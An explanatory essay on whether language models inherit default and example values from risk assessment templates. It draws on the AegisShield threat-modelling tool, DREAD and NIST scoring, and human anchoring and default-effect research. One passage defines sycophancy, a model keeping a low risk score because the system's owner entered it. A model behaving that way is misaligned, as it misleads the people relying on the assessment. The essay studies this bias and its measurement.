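# Do language models copy the default values in risk assessment templates?

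## What a risk assessment template puts in front of a model

A risk assessment is a written judgement about what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is, and how much harm would follow. Security teams, safety engineers and auditors usually write these assessments on standard forms, and large language models (programs that generate text, such as ChatGPT) now fill in some of those forms. The form, or template, is often partly filled in already. It may contain a default value, which stays unless somebody changes it, a sample row that shows the layout, or a score left over from last year. A value is inherited if it appears in the finished assessment because it was in the template, and not because the evidence supports it. Someone who reads only the finished assessment cannot easily tell whether a score was inherited or worked out from the evidence.

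### The documents and their scores

Four kinds of document matter most. A threat model deals with attackers. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes threat modeling as a methodical review of a system's design to find and correct security problems. A hazard analysis deals with accidents, such as a brake sensor that fails or a pump that delivers too much of a drug. An audit is an independent check of a system or an organisation against its stated requirements. A risk register is a running list of known risks, one to a row. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, includes a sample register with twelve fields, including the risk's description, likelihood, impact, owner and status.

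The simplest scoring rule multiplies likelihood by impact. NIST calls the product the exposure, and organisations rank their risks by it. If both fields run from 1 to 5, a risk with likelihood 2 and impact 4 has an exposure of 8. If a default raises the likelihood to 3, the exposure becomes 12, so a one-point error in one field can move a risk well up the list.

Threat modelling has its own vocabulary. STRIDE is a list of six types of threat, and Hernan and colleagues pair each with the security property it violates:

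- Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) violates authentication.
- Tampering violates integrity.
- Repudiation (doing something and plausibly denying it) violates non-repudiation.
- Information disclosure violates confidentiality.
- Denial of service violates availability.
- Elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have) violates authorization.

The analyst breaks the system into parts and considers the threat types that apply to each. In the article's example, a sales force sends accounting files over the internet to a company server. Someone could alter the files on the way, read them, or block access to the server on the last day of a quarter. According to the article, there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Without an agreed right answer to compare it with, a copied value is hard to catch.

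STRIDE names threats but does not rank them, so many teams rank them with DREAD, which gives each threat five scores: damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) traces the method to Microsoft and a 2003 book, and notes that Microsoft no longer uses it, though various companies and government bodies still do. In the Wisconsin version, the analyst scores each factor from 0 to 10 and adds up the five scores. Other users take the average, on a scale from 1 to 10.

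### How a model fills in the form

Grofsky (2025) built and evaluated AegisShield, a threat-modelling tool, in a thesis that shows the process in unusual detail because it prints the prompts. Grofsky ran the tool on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, but the design is still in use. STRIDE GPT, the open-source project AegisShield grew out of, offers DREAD scoring and works with models released in 2026.

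The user describes the system and answers questions about the type of application, the industry, how sensitive the data are, whether the system faces the internet, and how people log in. The software adds known vulnerabilities from a US government database and recent attack reports from a public exchange, then combines everything into one prompt. The prompt opens with a role (a security expert with more than twenty years of experience) and numbered instructions. The user's answers and the fetched data come next, and an example of the expected output comes last.

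The model receives the system description and the template together as one continuous text. Only the surrounding words show which part is evidence and which is layout. A person filling in a paper form has the same two things, but usually also remembers something about the system itself. The model has only the prompt and general knowledge from training.

The answer must fit a schema, which specifies the fields it must contain and the kind of value allowed in each. AegisShield uses JSON, a common text format of named fields. Grofsky uses structured output because it is easier for software to read, more consistent and, in Grofsky's view, less likely to contain made-up content. The software passes the list of threats to a second prompt for DREAD scoring, where the model must return five whole numbers between 1 and 10 for each threat. A program averages the five numbers and prints a table. Further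 prompts use the same threats to generate mitigations, test cases and a diagram of possible attacks.

A schema of this kind constrains little beyond the form of an answer, so five 7s in a row would pass. It also has no value for "not known", so the model has to produce a number even where the description lacks the relevant information. In Grofsky's sample report, on a drone rental service, the entry for authentication method reads "N/A", and the report recommends that the user supply those details. Yet the threat that an attacker impersonates a drone operator gets an 8 for exploitability, based on an assumption that the operators' authentication is weak or absent. That assumption may be reasonable, but a number from elsewhere in the prompt has the most room to influence the score when information is missing like this.

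### What a template can pass on

The simplest case is a prefilled value, such as a likelihood field that already reads 3 or a drop-down set to "medium". AegisShield, for example, fixes the answer to its question about the user's technical level at medium. The software itself prints this setting in the report, so finding it there isn't evidence about the model.

An example entry is a sample row or value that shows the format. In AegisShield's prompt for finding threats, the sample rows hold dummies such as "Example Scenario 1" and "Example Potential Impact 1", so copying them would be obvious. The DREAD prompt, however, contains real numbers. Its first sample threat, a fake login provider that tricks users, has scores of 8, 6, 5, 9 and 7. The second, an attacker who intercepts the login exchange, has 8, 7, 6, 8 and 6. Both sets average exactly 7.0. According to AegisShield's *DREAD Risk Assessment*,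 a page of the tool's documentation, threats that score 7.0 or higher typically need immediate attention.

Scale labels define what each number means, and they can shift a person's or model's rating even when the template has no default value. In the Wisconsin scale, an exploitability of 5 means that a vulnerability can be exploited with available attack tools. In AegisShield's documentation, a vulnerability with a ready-made attack in Metasploit, a widely used hacking toolkit, scores 9. Similar vulnerabilities could therefore get a 5 or a 9, depending on the scale. The prompt that GPT-4o received was less detailed than the documentation and had only three bands, with 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as medium, and 7 to 10 as high.

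NIST describes risk management as a cycle in which teams return to the register and revise it, so a model that updates a register may well receive the previous round's ratings along with the new evidence. These earlier ratings are the hardest values to judge, because a score that an expert set last spring may be a guess that nobody has revisited, or it may be the best information available about a system that has barely changed. A score of the second kind is an informative default, one that carries real evidence about the case.

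Finally, a template sets the structure of the assessment, including its columns, categories and number of rows. AegisShield's instructions call for "a mandatory multiple (3) credible threats if applicable" in each of the six STRIDE categories. That makes 18 threats, and Grofsky reports 18 per run, over 30 runs on each of 15 case studies, for 8,100 in all. Such a process would produce equally long lists for a system with two serious weaknesses and a system with forty. The number is not quite binding, though, since the drone report lists only 13 threats, with three each for spoofing and tampering, two each for the next three categories and one for elevation of privilege, perhaps because the instructions say "if applicable".

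The drone report also contains a clear case of inheritance. The prompt for the attack diagram includes a skeleton whose top box reads "Compromise of Application (CIA)", where CIA means confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the finished diagram, the top box reads "Compromise of DaaS Application (CIA)", where DaaS means drone as a service. The same six branches follow in the same order, and even the code comments have the same wording. This is not a fault, because the skeleton was meant to be reused, but it shows that GPT-4o, in this tool, carried a template's wording into its output while adapting some of it to the case.

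It is much less clear whether the scores carried over too. The 13 drone threats have an average risk score of about 6.8, close to the 7.0 of the examples, and all 65 individual scores lie between 4 and 9. One threat, data exposed through badly secured cloud storage, has scores of 8, 5, 6, 9 and 7, which match the first example with two neighbouring scores swapped. This is weak evidence of copying, because plausible attacks on a drone fleet with undocumented security might well deserve sixes and sevens, and near matches will happen by chance when scores fall in such a narrow range. Grofsky's three hypotheses concerned the threats' readability, their similarity to expert-written threats, and their mapping to a catalogue of attack techniques, but not their DREAD scores. Grofsky also reports no run with different example numbers.

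Such a run would be a swapped-default test, which repeats the same assessment with different values in the template to see whether the ratings change. For AegisShield, one could replace 8, 6, 5, 9 and 7 with, for example, 3, 2, 4, 1 and 2, keep the drone description unchanged, and score the same 13 threats again. If the average stayed near 6.8, the example values would not explain the original scores, at least for that system and that model. If it fell to 5, much of the original score would have come from the template.

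### Four effects and two measures

A rating can follow a template's value for several reasons, which researchers mostly study separately. In anchoring, a number seen before a judgement pulls the judgement towards it. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ask a model whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. An anchored answer shifts towards 2,500. In a default effect, a preselected option tends to be left in place. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, list some explanations from research on people: the option looks like a recommendation, changing it takes effort, and it draws attention away from the alternatives.

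A model copies an example when it reproduces content from a sample that was only meant to show the format. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user or another source appears to believe or want, such as when it keeps a low score because the system's owner entered it.

An 8 in a template could affect a model's score through anchoring, sycophancy, copying, or more than one of these at once. Anchoring should show up even when the number is in a sentence above the form and isn't presented as an answer. Sycophancy should depend on whose number it is. Copying should produce exact matches, while anchoring should move scores toward the number.

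The usual measure of anchoring comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, a psychology paper of 1995. They first had one group of people estimate a set of quantities with no anchor. They then took a low and a high anchor from the spread of those answers, at the 15th and 85th percentiles, and gave them to other people before the same questions. The anchoring index compares how far the answers moved with how far apart the anchors were:

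anchoring index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

On an invented risk form with a ten-point scale, a model's mean rating is 5.0 when the default is 2 and 6.8 when the default is 8. The ratings differ by 1.8 and the defaults by 6, so the index is 1.8/6 = 0.30. An index of 0 would mean that the default made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the ratings moved as far as the defaults did. Huang and colleagues, who use medians instead of means, put the typical human index at about 0.4 to 0.6.

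Both ends of the scale can occur in a single model. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, where it gave the answer it knew, and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where it roughly repeated the anchor. Neither figure transfers directly to a risk form, because a model assigning a DREAD score has no known answer to recall but does have a description to reason from.

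Montero-Porras and colleagues measure the effect of defaults with what they call net pull, which is the probability that the model gives a value when that value is prefilled, minus the probability that it gives the same value when nothing is prefilled. Suppose the model on the invented form answers 8 in 15% of cases when the field is empty and in 40% when it is prefilled with 8. The net pull is then 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Net pull ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative figure means that prefilling a value made the model less likely to give it.

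The two measures can disagree. If a default of 8 shifts every rating from 5 to 6, the net pull is zero because no rating equals 8. The anchoring index would register the shift if there was also a run with a low default for comparison. Neither measure shows which rating was correct, and ratings can be consistently wrong even when the index is 0.

### Three views of the problem

On the first view, a number already on the form biases the model's rating towards it, whether or not the number is well founded, as happens with people. This view's remedy is to hide such numbers until the model has finished rating.

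According to the second view, keeping a supplied value can be sound inference. If the default is a base rate, or a score carefully chosen by someone who knew the system, a model that ignored it would be discarding evidence. But the example scores in AegisShield's prompt describe attacks on a login system and carry no information about drones, so copying them into a drone assessment would be a mistake even on this view.

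The third view is that the problem is poor risk judgement rather than the template. A model that cannot tell a severe hazard from a mild one, in a car or a computer network, will also rate badly on a blank form, and removing the defaults will only make its errors less uniform.

The first two views disagree about whether models rely more on numbers that are more informative. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tests this directly by giving models the same high and low numbers under two descriptions, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a "reliable reference source". The study computes an anchoring index for each description, on a logarithmic scale because the quantities vary widely in size, and takes the difference. A model that uses evidence sensibly should shift its estimates toward the reliable source's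 numbers but not the random ones, so an equal shift toward both indicates a bias. The distinction is harder to draw with real templates, because they rarely state where a prefilled 3 came from.

The third view depends on how the ratings a model gives on an empty form compare with those of competent experts. If the empty-form ratings are already poor, a small anchoring index does little to show that the model's ratings are good, and a well-chosen default might even improve them. The question of whether the experimental results apply to risk forms affects all three views. Most of the experiments concern fjords, games and invented quantities, whereas a risk form requires a judgement about a described system, on a short scale, in a field that cannot be left empty.

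## First view: a value on the form pulls the rating towards itself

Psychologists have studied anchoring for about fifty years and have reported it in doctors, judges and auditors, sometimes with numbers that had nothing to do with the question. On the first view, these results are a warning about risk forms. If an irrelevant percentage can double a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk, a 3 already in a likelihood field could shift an assessor's rating without the assessor noticing. Many of the designs used in studies of language models come from this human research, so its gaps affect those studies too.

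### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. Before each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. The medians differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, so the anchoring index is 20/55, or about 0.36. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

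This experiment is the clearest case for the first view because the participants watched the number come up at random on a wheel. They had no good reason to treat it as evidence about the United Nations.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, and students who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the students multiplied the first few numbers, then adjusted upwards from the partial result, but not far enough. If so, an assessor given a blank field on a risk form may still anchor on a rough first guess.

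Tversky and Kahneman apply the idea to risk. A complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, malfunctions if any one of its essential components fails. Suppose a system has ten such components, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Someone who starts from 5% will probably adjust upwards too little, so Tversky and Kahneman predict that people will underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems. A hazard analysis template that lists component failure rates just above the box for the overall rating would give assessors this starting point.

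Whether a form asks for a value or a probability can also matter. In another experiment, one group considered 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and named values that they were 90% sure were too low or too high. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that the true figure lay above or below each one. If people were consistent, the second group would have answered 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who choose a value start from their best estimate, while people who judge a stated value start from that value or from even odds. Neither group was accurate. Events that the first group had treated as 10% likely happened 24% of the time, and events that the second group rated at 34% on average happened 26% of the time. People may therefore judge the same risk differently when a form asks "How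 likely is a loss above $1 million?" than when it asks "What loss has a 10% chance of being exceeded?"

### How well the effect has held up

Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 measured effects in their meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An effect of this size means that the average answer from people shown a high anchor exceeds roughly 80% of the answers from people shown a low one. However, the results varied a great deal, and almost 94% of that variation reflected differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast of the effect for any particular form.

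Anchors had smaller effects, or none, when they were random numbers, numbers on a different scale from the answer, or incidental numbers, which people see but do not have to compare with anything. Effects were also smaller when researchers paid people for accuracy, although payment did not reduce the effect in the wheel experiment.

A prefilled likelihood is on the same scale as the rating and in the same field, so the assessor has to decide whether to keep it. That is close to asking whether the true value is higher or lower. A score in a sample row about some other system is more like an incidental number, so the evidence from humans that it would affect the rating is weaker.

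The weaker results for random numbers are a problem for the first view, because its best argument is that people follow numbers they know to be worthless. If people follow random numbers less than other numbers, some of the usual effect may come from people who take the number as a hint, which can be sensible.

Anchoring is also less reliable when people state a preference than when they estimate a fact. Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* describes an attempt by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis to repeat a well-known 2003 experiment in which a random number influenced how much people would pay for ordinary goods. They found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries. Likelihood on a risk form is an estimate, so the stronger evidence applies to it. A field that records how much risk an organisation will accept is more like a price.

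### Why a number might pull

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, moves away from it, and stops too soon. In a later version of the theory, the person moves in steps and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose an assessor would accept any likelihood from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale. The assessor would move down from a default of 8 and stop at 6, or up from a default of 2 and stop at 4. The anchoring index is (6 − 4)/(8 − 2), or 0.33, although both ratings are within the range the assessor considers reasonable.

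Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this theory into a formula so that they could test it. A person makes a fixed number of steps of equal size, with a pause before each:

adjustment after time t = (number of whole pauses that fit into t) × (step size), up to the maximum number of steps

If each step is 100 km, each pause lasts two seconds and the person takes at most five steps, the estimate has moved 300 km after seven seconds. After ten seconds it has moved 500 km and stops. Under this formula, people with less time should give answers closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 898 people in total.

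| Task | Form of the answer | Did anchoring occur? | Did less time increase it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of rivers | A number | Yes | No |
| Distances between cities | A position on a visual scale | Mixed results | No |
| Comparing the number of b's and d's in a grid | A choice between two options | No | No |
| General-knowledge quantities from Jacowitz and Kahneman | A number | Yes | No |

In the river experiment, 180 people saw anchors that were either twice or about half the true length. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km longer for rivers with high anchors than for rivers with low ones, although the two sets of rivers had about the same true length. The group with a time limit took a median of 124 seconds, against 266 for the group without one, but was not significantly more anchored. This is fairly good evidence against the theory, though it is weakened because people with the time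 limit did not report feeling more hurried. The anchors were also presented as hints that the true length lay above or below them, so they carried real information, unlike the wheel.

The last column of the table gives evidence against insufficient adjustment, but the third column may matter more for risk forms. Anchoring appeared clearly only when people answered with a number. Many risk forms use a slider or a short list of labels such as low, medium and high, so an effect found with typed numbers may be weaker on them. Two experiments are not enough to settle this, especially because the tasks changed along with the answer format.

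Strack and Mussweiler offer a rival explanation, selective accessibility, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. When people consider whether the true value is above or below an anchor, they look for evidence that the anchor could be right. That evidence is then easier to recall when they make their own estimate. For an attack on a drone rental service, an assessor who considers an exploitability of 8 may think of operators with weak passwords, while one who considers a 2 may think of the skill needed to take over a radio link. Both facts can be true, but the assessors give different ratings because each has different evidence in mind.

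This explanation has problems too. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its main findings. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified, though they still think some kind of adjustment theory has the best prospects. For now, the effect on numerical estimates is much better established than any account of its cause, so it is hard to argue from the human mechanism that a language model must, or cannot, behave the same way.

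### Doctors' estimates and doctors' decisions

Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) ran the human experiment most like filling in a risk form, reported in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*. They posted a written case to 461 family doctors in Iowa, and 191 replied. The patient was a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain, a slight fever, shortness of breath and a fast heartbeat. Some of her symptoms suggested a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in the lungs. Other findings, including a nearly normal chest X-ray and no swelling in her legs, made that diagnosis less likely.

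Each doctor first said whether the chance of an embolism was greater or less than a given figure, 1% for some and 90% for others. The doctors then gave their own estimate and ticked the next steps they would take. The average estimate was 23% after the low anchor and 53% after the high one. That gives an anchoring index of 30/89, or 0.34, which is close to the figure for the wheel. These were professionals judging a described case in their own field. But Brewer and colleagues did not tell them that the anchors were arbitrary, so some may have taken the 90% as a clue to the real chance.

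Holding doctors accountable for their answers made no difference to the anchor's effect. Some of the doctors read that a patient advocacy group would review their answers, gave times when reviewers could contact them, and had to justify their answers in writing. Their average estimates were 21% and 54%, compared with 24% and 53% for the others. Fewer doctors replied in the accountable group, but the two groups were similar in age and experience. The same instructions did change the doctors' answers to other cases in the survey, so they were strong enough to have some effect. Asking an assessor to justify a rating may therefore do little to remove an anchor's influence, even if the justification is sincere.

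The doctors' treatment decisions, however, had almost no relation to the anchor. Brewer and colleagues scored these decisions by each doctor's most aggressive step, with 1 for waiting, 2 for tests, and 3 for drugs or a hospital stay. An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 81 HIV-positive patients, had the same pattern. The patients judged the chance that a partner would catch HIV after a condom broke, and their average estimates were 43% after an anchor of 1% and 64% after an anchor of 90%. But the advice they would give the partner did not differ significantly.

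The high anchor raised doctors' estimates but not their treatment scores, even though doctors who gave higher estimates chose more aggressive treatment. Brewer and colleagues split the anchor's effect on treatment into a part that runs through the estimate and a part that does not. They used standardised coefficients, in which 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in one quantity goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in another. The coefficient was 0.51 from anchor to estimate and 0.46 from estimate to treatment, so the part through the estimate was 0.51 × 0.46, or about 0.23. The remaining part was −0.24, meaning that among doctors with the same estimate, those who had seen the high anchor treated less aggressively. The two parts nearly cancel, which leaves the observed total of −0.01.

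Brewer and colleagues favour the explanation that the anchor distorts the scale. Thinking about 90% would make small differences near the top of the scale seem larger, so 50% would feel further from 90%, and therefore lower, than usual. The doctor would then write down a higher number without being more worried about the patient. The researchers also consider a simpler possibility, that some doctors are worriers who want to do more and raise their estimates to justify it. Worry would then link high estimates with aggressive treatment, and an anchor that changed the estimate but not the worry would not change the treatment. The treatment score was also coarse, with 112 of the 174 doctors it covered in the middle category, so it could have missed small changes in concern.

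This result offers little reassurance about risk registers. The doctors could see the whole case when they chose a treatment, so they did not have to rely on the percentage they had just written, whereas readers of a risk register often see little more than the scores. Brewer and colleagues suggest that a doctor might similarly pass an anchored estimate to a patient who then acts on it, but they did not test this.

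A fixed rule removes the protection. If a hospital ordered a scan for every patient whose estimated risk was above 30%, the average estimate in the high-anchor group would lead to a scan, and the average in the low-anchor group would not. Risk forms often use rules like this. With AegisShield's threshold of 7.0, an anchor that moved a score from 6.8 to 7.2 would change how a team treated the threat, even if nobody felt more worried about it.

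Anchors do affect decisions that are numbers. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe judges who set a prison sentence for the same crime after considering a prosecutor's demand. Those who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12 months, an anchoring index of about 0.36. A computer science student had played the prosecutor, so the demand was not based on legal expertise. A DREAD score that is used directly in a ranking is also a number, so in this respect it is closer to a prison sentence than to the doctors' choice of treatment.

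### Auditors and the figures already in the file

Auditors work much like someone completing a risk form, because they judge a client's accounts while looking at figures that the client or last year's audit team has already written down. In *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, Joyce and Biddle (1981) ran experiments on whether auditors follow the rules of probability or start from an anchor and adjust.

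In the teaching text *Judgment and Decision Making*, Bazerman includes a question adapted from Joyce and Biddle's work. Students say whether significant fraud by executives occurs at more than 10 in every 1,000 companies audited by the largest accounting firms, and then estimate how many. Half of Bazerman's students see 200 instead of 10. Those who see 10 give estimates about half as large, on average, as those who see 200, and most students say the number they saw did not affect them.

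The anchoring index may be small despite the halving, because the anchors are so far apart. If the two averages were 20 and 40 per 1,000, for example, the index would be 20/190, or 0.11. The practical effect could still be large, since an auditor who thinks fraud is twice as common has reason to check much more. These results come from a classroom, and students have less knowledge of fraud than auditors to set against the anchor.

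*Outside auditors should be wary of information provided by management, study shows* (Mccune, 2017) reports an experiment by Nate Newton and colleagues at the University of Missouri. Practising auditors estimated the costs of a fire at a fictional company, using a range of possible costs and a set of estimates from the company. The researchers concluded that information from management can influence and mislead auditors. A similar situation is common in risk assessment, where the owner of a system fills in a provisional score before the assessor starts. The experiment is weaker evidence of anchoring than the wheel experiment, though. The company's managers know something about the fire but also have an interest in the answer, so an auditor should give their figures some weight, and it is hard to say how much is too much.

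Presutti (1995), in *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, had auditors from accounting firms and a government audit service estimate the overall error rate in a set of records from the rate in a sample. Adding the previous year's information appeared to reduce anchoring, because it made the auditors less confident that the sample's error rate represented an acceptable rate overall. An earlier result can therefore make an assessor less likely to accept another number too easily. In a risk register, hiding last year's score could remove a useful check as well as a possible bias.

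In a more recent experiment with 85 auditors in Switzerland, *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021) found anchoring overall, but less of it among auditors who knew about such biases. This knowledge may help, but those auditors may also have differed in other ways or recognised the type of experiment. Henrizi and colleagues note that their tasks were much simpler than real audit work and that they couldn't be sure such a small sample was representative.

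Hunziker and Keimer (2017), in *Anchoring and Adjustment Effects on Audit Judgements*, report research based on a master's thesis by Himmelsbach. The evidence of anchoring was weakest for the judgement of whether a company can stay in business, which has the greatest effect on the auditor's report. Hunziker and Keimer suggest that auditors may be less prone to anchoring when the judgement is essential. If that also held for risk forms, anchors would distort ratings most in routine rows. However, the experiment divided only 85 people between two conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

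Evidence from real audits is harder to interpret. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors’ Assessment of Client Risk* compares clients within the same audit office and finds that auditors act more cautiously when a client looks risky next to the office's other clients, after controlling for the client's actual risk. The paper describes this as anchoring on the other clients. But in the wheel experiment answers moved towards the anchor, whereas here low-risk clients seem to make a risky client look even riskier. The same effect could make a moderate risk look severe in a risk register that lists mostly minor ones. The finding depends on how well the study's controls capture actual risk, because any risk that the auditors noticed but the data didn't include would look like bias.

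### When the default simply stays

A default value can end up in a finished form without changing anyone's judgement, most simply because leaving it there takes less effort than changing it. Bazerman describes American retirement plans in which many employees take years to sign up. When companies enrol employees automatically and let them opt out, participation rises significantly. An employee who never opens the paperwork has made no estimate of how much to save that a default could anchor. Someone filling in a 200-row risk register could likewise leave a column of 3s in place to save effort. Effort is a less convincing explanation for a language model that has to write out every field anyway.

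Another explanation is that people treat the default as a reference point and see any change from it as a gain or a loss. Bazerman gives the example of a disease that will kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes are described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, most people prefer the gamble. On a risk form with a default of "medium", an assessor who changes the rating to "low" may be blamed for an accident, and one who changes it to "high" may commit the team to expensive safeguards. If the assessor gives both possible losses more weight than the gains, the rating stays at medium. An assessor may also keep the default because it looks like a recommendation.

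Default effects can be far larger than the anchoring effects described above. Bazerman cites Johnson and Goldstein's comparison of organ donation policies, in which consent rates ranged from 4.25% to 44% in countries where people had to opt in and from 85.9% to 99.98% where they had to opt out. The highest opt-in rate was about 42 percentage points below the lowest opt-out rate. But countries differ in more than their forms, and the rates include people who never thought about the question. The comparison also cannot give a net pull, because that requires a form with nothing filled in, and both policies have a default, either "no" or "yes".

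Organ donation also differs from risk assessment because people usually make the decision only once and have no duty to examine the evidence. An assessor is supposed to consider every row, and a reviewer may check whether they did. Defaults would probably affect a careful assessor less than a person who ignores a donation form, though a long and tedious register could narrow the difference.

Anchoring and default effects can produce the same average rating. Suppose 100 assessors would give a threat an average likelihood of 4.5 out of 5 on an empty form. With a default of 3, 40 of them leave the field alone without considering the threat, and the other 60 still give an average of 4.5. The overall average falls to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 3.9. If anchoring were responsible, the ratings from those 60 assessors would also have moved towards 3. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher needs the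 individual ratings and ideally a record of which fields each assessor edited.

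## Second view: keeping a supplied value can be sound inference

An assessor may have a good reason to keep a default of 3. If the person who chose it had just gone through the incident records of fifty similar systems, the 3 is evidence about the system under review. On the second view, wheel-of-fortune experiments don't settle how people should use such a default, because they show only how people respond to uninformative numbers.

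### Defaults as recommendations

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, reported four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Some participants played a policymaker and chose the default for everyone else. Those who were willing to donate their own organs, and who thought others should, more often made donation the default. Participants who saw a policymaker's choice thought that one who made donation the default was more likely to be a donor and to believe that people ought to donate.

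McKenzie and colleagues conclude that default effects arise partly because the choice of default reveals the policymaker's attitude. Some of the gap between opt-in and opt-out countries may come from people who take the default as advice. Following that advice is reasonable as long as defaults reflect what the people who set them think, as they did in these experiments.

A replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, added a condition with no default. People still drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitude, and they saw a default of not enrolling as closer to no default than a default of enrolling was. Nobody in these experiments rated a risk, but something similar could happen on a risk form, where a prefilled "low" might look like an untouched field and a prefilled "high" like somebody's decision.

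An organ donation default reflects what its author thinks people should do, but a likelihood default would have to reflect what its author believes about the world, and the author may have no such belief. A security lead might set exploitability to 7 because most of last year's findings were easy to exploit, in which case the 7 reflects a base rate. A programmer might enter 7 only because the software crashes on an empty field, and the resulting form would look identical.

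An unchanged default is also harder for the next reader to interpret than a changed one. If an assessor changes a 3 to a 5, the reader learns that the assessor thought about the row, whereas an assessor who leaves the 3 may have agreed with it, trusted its author or skipped it. A default that stays in place through three annual reviews can look well confirmed even if nobody has examined it.

### Anchoring as a saving of effort

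Staying close to a supplied number can also make sense because thinking takes time. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, modelled estimation as a chain of random steps from a starting value. If the chain runs long enough, its values reflect everything the person believes about the quantity. Before that, during a period called burn-in, they are biased towards the starting value. Each step takes as long as the last but removes less error, so a person with limited time may do best to stop while the estimate is still biased.

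As a simplified example, suppose an assessor rating a risk on a ten-point form would settle on 6 after unlimited thought. Each step of thought halves the remaining distance to 6, and a step is worth taking only if it moves the rating by at least 0.3. From a default of 2, the rating goes to 4, 5 and 5.5, then stops because the next step would add only 0.25. From a default of 8, it goes to 7 and stops at 6.5. The anchoring index is (6.5 − 5.5)/(8 − 2), or 0.17, even though the assessor has made the best use of the time. If errors in this row mattered more, so that a step of 0.1 was worth taking, the index would fall to 0.04.

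Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, found that a model of this kind could explain ten known features of anchoring. In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted less when time was penalized and more when errors were, whether they had produced the anchor themselves or been given it. But Röseler and colleagues found no more anchoring under a time limit, and the doctors studied by Brewer and colleagues were no less anchored when they had to justify their answers. If anchoring mainly saved effort, the time limit should have increased it and having to justify answers should have reduced it.

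On this account, someone with 200 rows to fill in by Friday may be right to stop early, but the people who rely on the register still get biased scores. The account also applies poorly to language models, because writing a 6 takes a model about as much computation as writing a 2. A model that reasons at length before answering could similarly stop too soon, but the experiments that support the account were on people.

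### Weighing a default by its precision

When a default does carry information, statistics offers a standard rule for how far to rely on it. Each estimate gets a weight equal to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

combined rating = (precision of own rating × own rating + precision of default × default) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

Suppose an assessor reads the description of a system and rates the likelihood of an attack at 7 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The template's default is 4, which comes from records of similar systems and has a standard deviation of 1. Weighting each value by its precision (1/variance) gives a combined rating of (0.25 × 7 + 1 × 4)/1.25 = 4.6. The variance of the combined rating is 1/1.25 = 0.8, compared with 4 for the assessor's own rating, so an assessor who ignored the default would have an expected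 squared error five times as large.

Now suppose that the 4 is a placeholder that somebody typed to show that the field takes a number. It has no precision, so the best rating is still 7. If the assessor gives the 4 the same weight as before, the result is again 4.6, which is now 2.4 points too low. With an impact of 8, the exposure falls from 56 to about 37. The assessor will also be too confident, believing that the standard deviation is about 0.9 when it is still 2.

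In this example the default has 80% of the weight, so raising it by one point raises the combined rating by 0.8. A perfect reasoner would thus have an anchoring index of 0.8 when the default is the base rate and 0 when it is the placeholder. A high index therefore doesn't show that a model has made a mistake unless the test also establishes how much weight the default deserved.

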